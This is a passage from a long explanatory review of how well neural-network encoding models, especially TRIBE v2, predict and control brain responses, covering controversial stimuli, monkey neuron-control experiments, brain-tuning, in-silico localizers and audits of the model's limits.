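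A tie like this may mean that the networks have all found the same solution, as Daniel Yamins's idea of convergent evolution would suggest. The differences in their design would then be superficial, and each might be a fair model of the brain. But the tie could also mean that the test is too easy, so that networks with quite different solutions can pass it.

The fitting procedure makes the second possibility more likely because it usually adjusts hundreds or thousands of weights for each neuron or voxel, which can compensate for poor features. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two models make identical predictions for every possible image, even though one holds the relevant information in a single unit and the other spreads it over many. To expose such differences, the researchers limited the number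 of units the fit could use. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a random network began to catch up with a trained one only when the fit could use hundreds of units. TRIBE v2's output layer has 1,152 weights for every vertex, so a good fit at one vertex is also weak evidence that the model represents things as the brain does.

### Images that make models disagree

If two networks have found the same solution, they should agree on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, describes a way to check this in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he had just published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. Researchers use AI to create "controversial" stimuli, for which the models predict different responses, and then see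 which prediction matches the response of a person or an animal. Kriegeskorte says the method isn't limited to vision. One could test the letter-counting model, for example, with words like "though", which has six letters but only two sounds, and "box", which has three letters but four sounds.

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) explains why ordinary photographs often fail to distinguish between models. People tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by detecting the type of camera, and it would agree with people on nearly every photograph despite using a completely different method. A less accurate network that relied on the animals' appearance would be a better model of human vision.

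Golan and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, which many kinds of network recognise almost perfectly. To find an image that model A would identify as a 3 and model B as a 7, they maximised

*c* = min{ *p*(A, 3), 1 − *p*(A, 7), *p*(B, 7), 1 − *p*(B, 3) }

where *p*(A, 3) is the probability model A gives that the image contains a 3. The score *c* is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only when each model is confident in its own digit and rejects the other's. The computer started with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise *c*. An image counted as controversial if *c* reached 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, whatever people see in it.

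The researchers made images for all 36 pairs of nine models. Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, giving the probability that each digit was present. Most of the networks were discriminative, meaning they learn only to sort images into categories. Images made for two of these networks usually looked meaningless to people, even though both networks were confident, so the images were evidence against both. The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative, meaning it learns what each digit can look like and chooses the digit most likely to have produced the image. In a second experiment with small photographs of objects, a hybrid of the two approaches did best. No model fully explained the ratings.

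The experiment distinguished between models that had tied on ordinary digits, and the result favours a particular theory of how people recognise things. However, it measured people's judgments rather than their brain activity, and on much simpler tasks than watching a film. If the aim is to forecast responses to ordinary images, it is reasonable to consider a model's failure on doctored noise unimportant, since nobody needs to see a 3 in it. But unfamiliar images are useful for learning how people see, because they reveal the assumptions a system relies on when its training gives no direct answer.

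### Using models to control neurons

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have applied a similar idea to neurons in monkeys. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) reported differences between leading models that had seemed to predict neural activity equally well. The differences appeared when the team used the models to synthesise images meant to control a neuron's firing precisely. The team designed each set of images to produce 11 firing rates, some far outside the neuron's usual range.

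Binxu Wang, one of the researchers, described the procedure a year earlier in a conference abstract (Wang 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). Five macaques looked at about 1,000 natural images while electrodes recorded neurons in three areas of the visual cortex. Overnight, the team fitted encoding models using the features of ten existing networks. They used each model to alter ten starting images, strengthening or weakening the features it relied on until it predicted the desired response. In a second session, they showed the monkeys the altered images and compared the neurons' firing with the predictions.

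All the networks except the older AlexNet had predicted responses to natural images about equally well. But their altered images looked different, and those from networks with adversarial training were consistently better at controlling the neurons. In adversarial training, developers make small changes to each image to fool the network, and train it to give the right answer anyway. Such networks tend to rely more on overall shapes and less on fine texture, and their altered images also looked more shape-like.

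Prince and colleagues report a smaller comparison between two versions of the ResNet-50 network. They recorded from patches of IT cortex that respond to faces and chose the five most reliable sites in each of two monkeys. The table shows the average correlation between the intended and actual responses.

| Source of the altered images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
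| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The two versions did about equally well on natural images, but the standard version relied more on textures such as hair and fur, and the adversarially trained one on the outlines of faces. Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one version predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the adversarially trained version's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but the gap is large and appeared in both animals.

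Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on how natural images vary. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a coarse feature *s*, while the fitted model also uses a fine texture *t*:

actual response = *s*

predicted response = *s* + 3*t*

In natural images, coarse features vary much more than fine ones. If the coarse feature *s* has a variance of 1, the fine feature *t* has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. Because *t* varies so little, the mistaken weight on it hardly affects the correlation, and fitting the model to such images does little to correct it.

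Suppose a researcher tries to use the model to raise the neuron's response by 10. The most efficient change, according to the model, is to raise each feature in proportion to its weight, so *s* goes up by 1 and *t* by 3. The predicted response rises by 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, but the actual response rises by only 1, which noise could easily hide in a real recording.

The theory also explains why some models whose own images failed to drive the neurons could still predict which of the other models' images would work. In the example, an image that raises *s* by 10 and leaves *t* unchanged raises both the predicted and the actual response by 10. The poor model had the right feature, mixed with a wrong one that did no harm until the researchers used the model to design images. So a model that fails to control a neuron may still have learned something about it.

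These studies did not include TRIBE v2, but it too learned from natural stimuli using features from existing networks, so it could have the same kind of hidden error. The theory gives much more reason to distrust its predictions for a film or sound optimised to produce a strong predicted response than for an ordinary film.

Passing the test would not prove that a model works like the brain either. ResNet-50 processes an image in one direction, whereas the visual cortex also has extensive feedback connections. The control experiments do show which networks rely on features close to those that the neurons respond to.

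### More accurate networks, worse models of vision

Yamins's convergence argument implies that as networks get better at a task the brain also performs, they should become more like the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that this used to be true for object recognition but no longer is. On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks predicted neurons in monkeys' IT cortex better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose to about 70%. At that accuracy, they explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have tended to predict the neurons less well.

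Networks on Brain-Score come from many contributors, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a single library, using recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. The trend reversed in this test too. About 30% of the networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size nor design nor the variety of training data explained why some predicted the neurons better than others.

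Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks recognise objects in ways that brains do not. They used an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that were most useful for recognising the object, then correlated these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. More accurate networks matched them less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Adversarial training also did well in the monkey experiments, which measured something quite different.

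The researchers then trained networks to recognise objects while keeping their maps close to the human ones. This made the networks' decisions more human-like and improved their predictions of IT neurons' activity. Deep networks can evidently become better models of vision, but Linsley and colleagues argue that this won't happen as a by-product of making AI more accurate. They want vision scientists to train networks using the kinds of data and learning principles that shape biological vision.

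The convergence argument may still hold if ImageNet is the wrong task. Monkeys did not evolve to sort internet photographs into a thousand categories, and a network trained on something closer to an animal's life could plausibly converge with the brain again. But researchers would have to name the task in advance, because if they choose it after seeing which one gives the best match, the match is no longer much evidence that the task shaped the brain.

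This evidence also applies to TRIBE v2 only by analogy. Its video network learned from unlabelled video, which may be closer to an animal's experience than labelled photographs are. Still, replacing the model's borrowed networks with the latest ones would not necessarily make it more brain-like.

### AI models as model organisms

Researchers who use these models to study the brain can accept all of this evidence and still keep using them. They can reply that the experiments show why harder tests are needed, and that such tests were possible because the models are so easy to manipulate. Nobody can remove the letter count from a listener's brain. Oota and colleagues considered removing it from the brain recordings, but removed it from the language models instead because recordings are noisier and the removal would have been less reliable. The Harvard team could create images from ten networks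 overnight because it could calculate exactly how each pixel affected each prediction.

I find this reply persuasive as a defence of the method, but it does not justify any conclusion that researchers have already drawn from a prediction score alone. Harder tests require new recordings as well as more computing, because a controversial image is only useful once somebody has shown it to a person or an animal.

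Toneva suggests treating AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies. The builder of a traditional computational model starts from a hypothesis and specifies the mechanisms, but neuroscientists did not design a language model's mechanisms and mostly don't know what they are. On her view, a high prediction score is a reason to start studying a model. Researchers would first find out what it computes, then disturb parts of it to see which ones matter for its resemblance to the brain, and only then use it to form hypotheses about the brain.

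One weakness of the comparison with animals is that a language model shares no ancestor with people. Biologists have good reason to expect that a finding in mice might hold in people, because the two species inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. A language model's resemblance to a brain comes from having learned from things people wrote or said, and Toneva herself notes that it reflects neither the brain's anatomy nor its evolution. Researchers therefore need some other reason to think that a mechanism they find in the model also exists in people.

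### Brain-tuning and RABBiT

Toneva proposes making the models more like brains. In brain-tuning, researchers further train an existing AI model on brain recordings, which changes its internal representations. TRIBE v2 does not do this, because the existing networks it uses stay frozen. Toneva reports that brain-tuned speech models predict brain activity in new people hearing new stories, use features beyond word length, and match the brain's stages of processing more closely than the original models do.

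Her most direct test so far is *RABBiT*, which she built with Omer Moussa. It starts with Wav2Vec2.0, one of the two speech models that had failed in the language regions when Oota and colleagues removed the low-level features. Moussa and Toneva kept its 90 million original weights fixed but added about 1.2 million adjustable ones inside it, which change how it represents speech. A small transformer then learns which moments of the sound matter for each of 30 brain regions. The last stage adds a response that everyone shares to a correction for each person:

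predicted response = shared part + individual part

RABBiT's training data came from six people who each watched about 39 hours of *Friends*, but the model received only the soundtrack. For a new person, it uses the average of the six individual parts.

In the only comparison here that involved TRIBE v2 itself, Moussa and Toneva tested it against RABBiT on seven stories and an audiobook. The data came from 324 listeners, counting a person once for each story they heard. RABBiT predicted the average response better in the auditory cortex and the language regions of the temporal lobe. The two models did about equally well in the frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 did better in and around the precuneus, which is on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. Moussa and Toneva give figures for one story and one section of the audiobook, where RABBiT's average correlation across the language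 regions was higher by 0.10 and 0.12 respectively.

Some of that advantage may come from the test conditions. TRIBE v2 had no visual input, and Moussa and Toneva gave it the audio in chunks of about 62 seconds, though it was trained on 100-second windows. Its scores across the whole brain were still within the range Meta had published, so these conditions cannot have hurt its performance badly.

To see how much brain-tuning contributed, Moussa and Toneva trained a version of RABBiT without it. The score fell to about 60% of the full model's, the largest drop from removing any component. Replacing Wav2Vec2.0 with a speech model more than three times its size made almost no difference. Adapting the pretrained network to brain data therefore improved predictions of responses to speech far more than using a larger network did.

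RABBiT also adapts quickly to individuals. Moussa and Toneva adjusted about 115,000 of its weights using recordings from each new listener and tested it on a later part of the same story. The table gives the change in average correlation compared with RABBiT's predictions before it had any data from that person. The linear model, fitted separately to each listener, uses features from a brain-tuned speech model.

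| Recordings from the new person | RABBiT | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | +21% | −17% |
| 10 minutes | +31% | +2% |
| 20 minutes | +48% | +28% |
| 40 minutes | +56% | +49% |

The gains were largest in the higher language regions, where people differ most, which suggests that these differences are partly stable and not just noise. Toneva says the need for large amounts of brain data is one of the main obstacles to brain-tuning, and these results show a way to use less from each new person. Adding data from other laboratories is harder. When Moussa and Toneva added 63 hours of brain recordings from people listening to *The Moth*, RABBiT's average correlation on four test stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108.

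None of these scores shows that RABBiT predicts well for the right reasons, so Moussa and Toneva also examined what it had learned. For each brain region, the model learns a list of numbers that determines which parts of the sound it uses for that region. Starting from the primary auditory cortex, they repeatedly moved to the unvisited region with the most similar list. The path through nine regions closely followed the order in which neuroscientists think the brain processes speech, with a rank correlation of 0.95 in the left hemisphere and 0.92 in the right. Fewer than 0.4% of all possible ways of assigning the lists to the regions did as well. Nobody had given the model this order. However, the path may partly reflect where the regions are, because regions that process speech one after another are often neighbours, and neighbouring regions often have similar fMRI signals.

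They also ran a simulated localizer, playing the model 32 pairs of recordings, one intelligible and the other distorted until it could not be understood. The predicted responses to intelligible speech were stronger in much of the brain's language network, mainly on the left, as they are in people. But the distortion destroys speech sounds as well as meaning, so a model that had learned to detect speech sounds but not what words mean might produce the same result. Removing phonological features from the tuned model, as Oota and colleagues did with the original model, would better test whether it has learned anything about meaning.

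Brain-tuning does not reliably remove confounds, because it rewards any feature that helps predict the recordings. In natural stories, long words tend to have more sounds, and in *Friends* what viewers hear is correlated with what they see. A model tuned on such recordings can keep using these correlations and still predict brain activity well for new people and new stories, because the same correlations hold there.

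## Experiments run on TRIBE v2 instead of on people

Neuroscientists use experiments called localizers to find, for example, the part of the brain that responds to faces. They scan volunteers while showing them faces and other pictures, subtract one set of responses from the other, and look for places where the difference is large. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran several localizers in silico, using TRIBE v2's predicted responses instead of scans, to test whether a model trained on films, clips and stories also works for the brief, artificial stimuli of the laboratory. Researchers outside Meta have since run their own experiments on the model, with more mixed results.

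### A face localizer without a scanner

The pictures came from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a project whose volunteers did a series of classic experiments in a scanner. TRIBE v2 accepts pictures only as video, so d'Ascoli and colleagues turned each one into a still, one-second clip. They showed the model the clips in random order, one every eight seconds, and it predicted an average viewer's response. Predicted activity in the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that helps people recognise objects, peaked five seconds after each picture appeared. The researchers note that this matches the delay of the blood response, but they had built in much of that delay by shifting the training recordings by five seconds.

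They then computed a contrast for each category of picture. For faces, at vertex *v*, it is

contrast(*v*) = *ŷ*(*v*, faces) − *ŷ*(*v*, other pictures)

where each *ŷ* is the average predicted response five seconds after a picture of that kind. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes such contrasts as the standard method behind the discovery of regions selective for faces, bodies and words. An encoding model extends the method to pictures that nobody has seen in a scanner.

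The language experiments took more preparation. The researchers translated IBC's French sentences into English, had a speech synthesiser read them aloud, and used speech recognition to find the time of each word. For the contrasts they followed IBC in fitting a general linear model. In its usual form, with two kinds of sentence, this is

*ŷ*(*v*, *t*) = *β*₁(*v*) × *x*₁(*t*) + *β*₂(*v*) × *x*₂(*t*) + error

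where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the time courses that a typical blood response to each kind of sentence would follow. The contrast is *β*₁ − *β*₂.

| Contrast | Regions that responded more in TRIBE v2's predictions |
|---|---|
| Faces and other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places and other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies and other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters and other pictures | Visual word-form area |
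| Speech and other sounds | Auditory association cortex; more weakly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Sentences about emotional and physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences and lists of words | Mainly the left hemisphere, including the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex and simple sentences | Mainly the left hemisphere, including Broca's area |

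These are the regions a neuroscientist would expect. To measure the agreement, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 parcels, averaged the contrast within each, and correlated the predicted values with those measured in IBC's volunteers. They describe the correlation for the visual maps as significant, but even a weak correlation can be significant with this many parcels. With 360 independent points, a correlation of just over 0.10 is significant at the usual 5% level, though it accounts for only 1% of the variance. Neighbouring parcels also tend to respond alike, which makes a chance match between two maps more likely. The match with the expected regions is better evidence of agreement than the significant correlation.

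The speech contrast was an easier test than the others because its stimuli came from Courtois NeuroMod, the dataset that supplied most of the model's training hours. The film that IBC used was not available, so the researchers compared Courtois NeuroMod passages with and without speech. The paper lists only three parcel labels for the four visual areas, so anyone repeating the visual comparisons will have to guess at one region.

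### What the borrowed networks can do without brain data

In a contrast, the constant in TRIBE v2's output layer cancels, which leaves only the weights **w**(*v*) and the numbers **h** that represent the stimulus:

contrast(*v*) = **w**(*v*) · [**h**(faces) − **h**(other pictures)]

The part in square brackets is the same at every vertex. If V-JEPA 2, the video network, represented faces and other pictures identically, it would be zero and the map blank, because the rest of the model has no other information about the picture. V-JEPA 2 learned to represent images without any brain data, and a modern vision network can easily separate faces from landscapes. TRIBE v2 had to learn from the scans where in the cortex that difference matters.

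TRIBE v2 had many chances to learn an association between faces and a patch of cortex from *Friends*, in which faces are on screen most of the time. The localizer therefore tests whether that association carries over from a sitcom to isolated photographs, and from the people in the training data to IBC's volunteers. The association did carry over, which is a success for a model never trained on such pictures. But the result does not show that TRIBE v2 could have discovered a face area absent from its training recordings.

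An obvious control would be to run the same localizers on a linear model with the same frozen features. If the same regions appeared, the localizer results would be evidence about the features and the scans, not about TRIBE v2's transformer. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the two models' prediction scores, but they report no localizer comparison with the linear model or with simple features such as edges, loudness or word length. The sentence contrasts most need the comparison with simple features, because a speech synthesiser may read a list of words with a different rhythm from a sentence, and complex sentences may contain longer words.

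The five components in the model's output layer, which resemble known brain networks, have the same weakness as evidence. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared them with maps from NeuroSynth, which combines published brain-imaging results by keyword, and each component correlated strongly with the map for one keyword, such as "language" or "motion". But the layer's weights were fitted to the recordings, so vertices that respond alike in them tend to receive similar weights. A linear model fitted to the same recordings might well have produced the same five networks.

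In *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026) ran an experiment on news headlines without measuring anyone's brain. They had two language models write thousands of sets of headlines with specified levels of six properties, including positivity, excitement and formality. They converted the headlines to speech, gave the speech and text to TRIBE v2, and trained another network to recover the six levels from the predicted brain activity. This network was more accurate than a language model that worked from the headlines themselves. However, TRIBE v2 contains a language model, Llama, which also received the headlines. Its features could carry their tone into the predictions whether or not a listener's brain responds to it. Bracher and colleagues therefore claim only that TRIBE v2's output preserves this information.

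### Finding the picture a region prefers

Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University ran the model in reverse. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), they searched for the still image that would make a chosen region respond most. They adjusted each image in 3,000 small steps to increase

(average predicted response in the region) − (average predicted response in the rest of the cortex)

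with a small penalty that discourages meaningless fine texture. Without the subtraction, the search tends to find images that activate many regions at once. Earlier studies often used an image generator to keep the results looking natural, but a generator can supply a convincing face on its own. Bladon and Bent did without one, so any face in their images had to come from TRIBE v2 or V-JEPA 2.

They repeated the search five times for each of seven regions. The images for V1, the first visual area, were dense with small edges. Those for V4, a later stage, had curves two to three times as large. The images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. For MT, an area that responds to motion, the search produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the images were still. This fits an older finding that photographs of things in motion activate MT in people.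 The images for the parahippocampal place area were only sets of parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent declined to interpret them as scenes.

This evidence is broader than what the localizers provide, because the researchers did not choose the categories in advance. It is also informal, since they judged the images by eye, ran no significance tests, and replaced one of the five face images in their published grid with the clearest face the procedure had produced. Predicted responses in neighbouring regions also overlapped, and the image made for V3 produced a stronger one in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

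The best image for the face area, a grey pattern of facial features, had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. If people responded the same way, the pattern would excite the face area four times as much as the photograph. Bladon and Bent do not expect this, because they think the search found an image that activates V-JEPA 2's face-related features more strongly than any photograph can. The Harvard experiments on monkeys support their caution, since images optimised with a standard network often failed to produce the predicted responses. Nobody has yet shown the images made with TRIBE v2 to a person in a scanner.

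### Maps that are missing

The experiments so far depend on what a stimulus contains, but some of the best-established findings in neuroscience concern where a stimulus appears. Each half of what a person sees activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Within each side, neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. The auditory cortex has a similar layout for pitch.

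Jakub Strawa tested these findings in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*. Before running TRIBE v2, he stated his hypotheses and tried his analysis on an artificial stand-in for the model. The analysis recovered known maps almost perfectly when he built them into the stand-in and found almost nothing when he left them out. A flaw in the analysis was therefore unlikely to explain a missing map in TRIBE v2.

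| Stimulus | Finding in people | Result in TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard on the left or right | The opposite side of V1 responds more | No detectable difference (effect size 0.05) |
| Rotating checkerboard wedge | Neighbouring patches prefer neighbouring directions | Correlation with the human map of −0.02 |
| Tones from 175 to 5,600 hertz | Preferred pitch changes steadily across the auditory cortex | Nearly the same preferred pitch everywhere |
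| Moving and still dots | MT and its neighbours respond more to motion | A strong difference in the right place (effect size 4.3) |

Of the 1% of vertices that most strongly distinguished moving from still dots, 22% were in the motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. Strawa had expected this. He had also expected the visual maps to be missing, because TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's features over the whole picture.

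The missing pitch map is more worrying because knowing how TRIBE v2 works was apparently not enough to foresee it. The model does not average its audio features over pitch, and Strawa had left open whether a map would appear. The middle half of the preferred pitches spanned only 0.14 octaves, compared with 2.0 octaves in the stand-in with a built-in map. He could not tell whether the training material, the audio network or the later stages of TRIBE v2 were responsible. The primary auditory cortex has only about 45 vertices at this resolution, so he could have missed a very fine map, but people's preferred pitches vary far more than the model's.

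Strawa used expanding rings to look for a map of distance from the centre of gaze and found none, with a correlation of −0.13 with the human map. When he changed the shape or size of the rings in three ways, the correlation became significant each time, ranging from 0.44 to 0.76. He suspects that the model was responding to some overall property of the image that changes with the rings, though he cannot exclude a weak real map. Someone who had started with different rings might have reported a successful replication. Even the motion result depended on an incidental choice, since the share of the most selective vertices that lay in the motion area fell from 22% to 11% when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos.

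Strawa recommends using TRIBE v2 for experiments on categories and features, but not for experiments that depend on position or pitch.

### Charts without the questions

In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While (2026) of Youngstown State University tested TRIBE v2 on stimuli quite unlike a film, the charts from a 2018 experiment by Walden and colleagues. In that experiment, twenty people in a scanner answered multiple-choice questions about data shown as either a bubble chart or a three-dimensional surface. Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and gave them to TRIBE v2 as silent three-second videos. They then checked whether the model predicted a stronger response to the same type of chart in each area of cortex where Walden and colleagues had reported a difference.

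The model predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 11 of 14 areas. Guessing would get at least that many right about 3% of the time if the areas were independent. Nasirzadeh Orang and While conclude that the agreement was concentrated in visual regions. By my count from their results, the direction was right in seven of eight visual areas and four of the other six, which is not a large gap for so few areas. The sizes of the predicted differences support their conclusion better. They ranged from 0.019 to 0.142 in the visual areas but were no larger than 0.021 in the frontal regions. The researchers could compare only directions with the human results, because the model predicts a single average response with no variation between people.

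For the same reason, the model's precision can be misleading. In the right superior frontal gyrus, the model predicted a difference of −0.011 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.013 to −0.010, but people had shown a difference in the opposite direction. The interval can be very narrow even when the prediction is wrong, because it reflects how much the predictions varied from chart to chart.

The volunteers had to answer a question that TRIBE v2 was not given. The model takes in language only as speech and its transcript, so adding the question would simulate someone hearing it, which did not happen in the scanner. The missing question might explain the small differences in the frontal regions, which are involved in working memory and choosing a response. Nasirzadeh Orang and While think it is a less likely explanation for the left superior parietal lobule, where the model predicted a stronger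 response to surfaces in both experiments but people had responded more to bubbles in the colour experiment. I would not rule it out, because parietal regions also help direct attention and eye movements, and the question determines where a reader looks.

TRIBE v2 has no input for a task, so it can't simulate the many experiments that keep the stimulus the same and change only the instructions. If volunteers watch the same film twice, first counting the faces and then memorising the buildings, the model receives identical input both times. It therefore predicts exactly zero difference at every vertex, even if the volunteers' brain activity differs. Much of what neuroscientists know about attention, memory and decisions comes from experiments of this kind. A researcher could add spoken instructions to the soundtrack, but the model hasn't been trained on data from people following them.

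### Predicted activity as training data

Benchetrit and colleagues, who are also at Meta, tested whether predicted responses can replace real ones in training decoders that identify which picture a person is looking at. They trained a decoder on some of a volunteer's real scans plus TRIBE v2's predictions for pictures the volunteer had never seen. They then tested it on real scans only, measuring how often the correct picture was among its ten best guesses.

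When real scans were scarce, adding predictions improved this score by up to 68%. In one dataset, a linear decoder trained on four hours of real scans plus predictions did as well as one trained on all 13 hours of real scans. Replacing the predictions with random noise or shuffling them between pictures worked less well. The predictions must therefore contain correct information about how the brain responds to particular pictures, even though, as the researchers point out, still images are well outside TRIBE v2's training. None of these controls used a simpler encoding model, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit depends on TRIBE v2's design.

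The predictions were a poor replacement for real scans. Linear decoders trained on predictions alone performed at chance on one of the two datasets and slightly above chance on the other. Beyond a certain amount, adding predictions to the real scans stopped helping and sometimes made the decoder worse. A plausible reason, given by Benchetrit and colleagues, is that the model predicts an average response and leaves out each person's anatomy and individual reactions.

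Mohammed, Gu and Fang (2026), in *EmoMind*, found a similar limit with emotions. Their system estimates 34 emotions from a person's scan and writes an emotional caption for the clip they watched. To test whether the captions followed the brain data, they supplied the emotions from a different clip and counted how often the caption kept the original clip's main emotion. This happened 2.8% of the time with real scans and 5.2% with TRIBE's predictions, so the captions still followed the predictions fairly well. But the pattern of similarities between clips matched the pattern between their captions much less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.635 with real scans to 0.166 with TRIBE's predictions.

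Some of that fall may be unrelated to TRIBE, because Mohammed and colleagues obtained the higher figure from 72 short clips and the lower one from nine long films. They also name TRIBE v2 but cite the article on the first version. Comparing real and predicted responses to the same clips would be much more informative.

### The YouTube correlation that disappeared

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested whether predicted brain activity could forecast behaviour. They compared TRIBE's predictions for the first minute of 48 videos with YouTube's replay curves, which show the moments viewers replay most. They describe the model as the winner of the Algonauts challenge, which was the first TRIBE, but the weights they name are those of TRIBE v2, and their output has the same 20,484 vertices as TRIBE v2's.

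They reduced the predictions to one number per second,

*e*(*t*) = √[average of *ŷ*(*v*, *t*)² over all vertices]

which is large when the predicted response is far from zero across much of the cortex. Viewers often replay the opening of a video, and predicted responses can also change steadily as a video goes on, so the two curves could match for reasons unrelated to the content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed a smooth trend over time from both. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack did about as well, at 0.04.

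The researchers then trained a model to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted activity and tested it on videos left out of the training. The correlation rose to 0.47, but a control that used the average replay curve of the other videos, without the brain predictions, also scored 0.47. When they removed the trend over time more thoroughly, the correlation fell to 0.14. The predictions for one video then matched the replay curves of other videos just as well, at 0.15, so the model had learned the typical shape of a replay curve and nothing specific to any video.

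The null result is fairly informative, because the replay curves are reliable and the data exclude correlations above about 0.14. It is weaker evidence against TRIBE v2 as a model of the brain. Sahu and Pandey had no scans of people watching these videos, so they could not check whether real brain activity, reduced in the same way, would have predicted replays. They also used only the cortical predictions, which leave out the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related region that helped forecast people's choices in earlier studies. Sahu and Pandey suggest that a model trained to predict average responses loses the details that matter for behaviour. That would fit the decoding results, but their evidence for it is a faint signal in the video features that was only borderline significant in one of two analyses.

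### From known findings to unknown ones

d'Ascoli and colleagues take the localizers as a sign that TRIBE v2 holds promise for real in silico experiments. The reasoning is that a model that recovers known findings is more likely to be right about unknown ones. This is how scientists check any new instrument, and it would be strange to ignore a model's record. How much a success counts, though, depends on whether an unreliable model would have failed the same test.

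The localizers were not very demanding in this respect. Effects usually become well known because they are large and easy to reproduce, and a new one is likely to be smaller. The borrowed features already distinguished the categories, most of which appeared in the training films. Researchers also knew that people show a difference for every contrast tested. The localizers did test for some errors, since the maps could have had activity in the wrong places, but they give little idea of how often TRIBE v2 would predict a difference between two conditions when people show none. The chart study has the same gap, because it checked only the areas where Walden and colleagues had found an effect.

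That missing number matters. Suppose a laboratory has 100 new hypotheses, ten of them true, and TRIBE v2 predicts an effect for nine of the true ones and for 20% of the 90 false ones. It would then predict 27 effects, of which nine would be real and 18 would not. The model would be a bad substitute for experiments, since a laboratory that published all 27 predictions without scanning anyone would be wrong about two-thirds of them. But it would be a very good way to choose experiments, since the laboratory could run 27 instead of 100 and lose only one true finding.

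The more modest proposals from d'Ascoli and colleagues are of the second kind. They suggest using TRIBE v2 to pilot studies with films, to screen experimental designs before booking a scanner, and to identify "the specific experiments most likely to improve our understanding". Meta's announcement goes further, promising that researchers can test hypotheses "without the need for human subjects in every experiment". Screening takes little computing time. Strawa's entire audit took about eight hours on one graphics processor, which he paid for himself, and the chart study needed about an hour for each set of 120 images.

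Screening can still fail badly if the hypothesis concerns something TRIBE v2 cannot represent. It would reject every true hypothesis that concerns the left and right sides of the visual field or depends on instructions. A laboratory should therefore first run a known effect of the same type, as Strawa did, and vary incidental details such as stimulus size. It could also estimate the false-alarm rate by giving the model pairs of conditions that produced no difference in a large group of volunteers. The Human Connectome Project, which scanned over a thousand people on several tasks, would be a good place to look for such pairs.

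## Findings made in a model first and then tested in a brain

The localizer experiments that d'Ascoli and colleagues ran on TRIBE v2 reproduced results that neuroscientists already had. To discover something new, researchers would have to get a result from a model that nobody had yet found in a brain, then test it in a brain with a measurement that could prove it wrong. That measurement should be independent of the recordings used to train the model, since any well-fitted model agrees with its own training data.

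A few studies at least partly meet this standard. They are the best support so far for the optimists in the dispute that The Transmitter reported, and the strongest use the MICrONS model of the mouse visual cortex.

### One core for many mice

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse watched videos with its head held still above a treadmill, while a microscope picked up the glow of active neurons and other instruments tracked the animal's pupil and running speed. One session gives only about an hour of data, too little to train a large network well, so the researchers pooled sessions from different animals.

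Their model has four parts. The first uses the position of the eye to work out what the mouse sees of the screen. The second turns running speed and pupil size into a description of the animal's state. The third, called the core, holds most of the model's capacity and converts the video into visual features at every location in the scene. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from the features at a single location:

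predicted activity of neuron *i* at time *t* = **w**(*i*) · **f**(*x*(*i*), *y*(*i*), *t*)

Here *x*(*i*) and *y*(*i*) are the coordinates of the place in the scene that the neuron responds to, **f** is the core's list of 512 features for that place, and **w**(*i*) contains the neuron's weight for each feature. TRIBE v2's output stage is similar but has no *x* and *y*.

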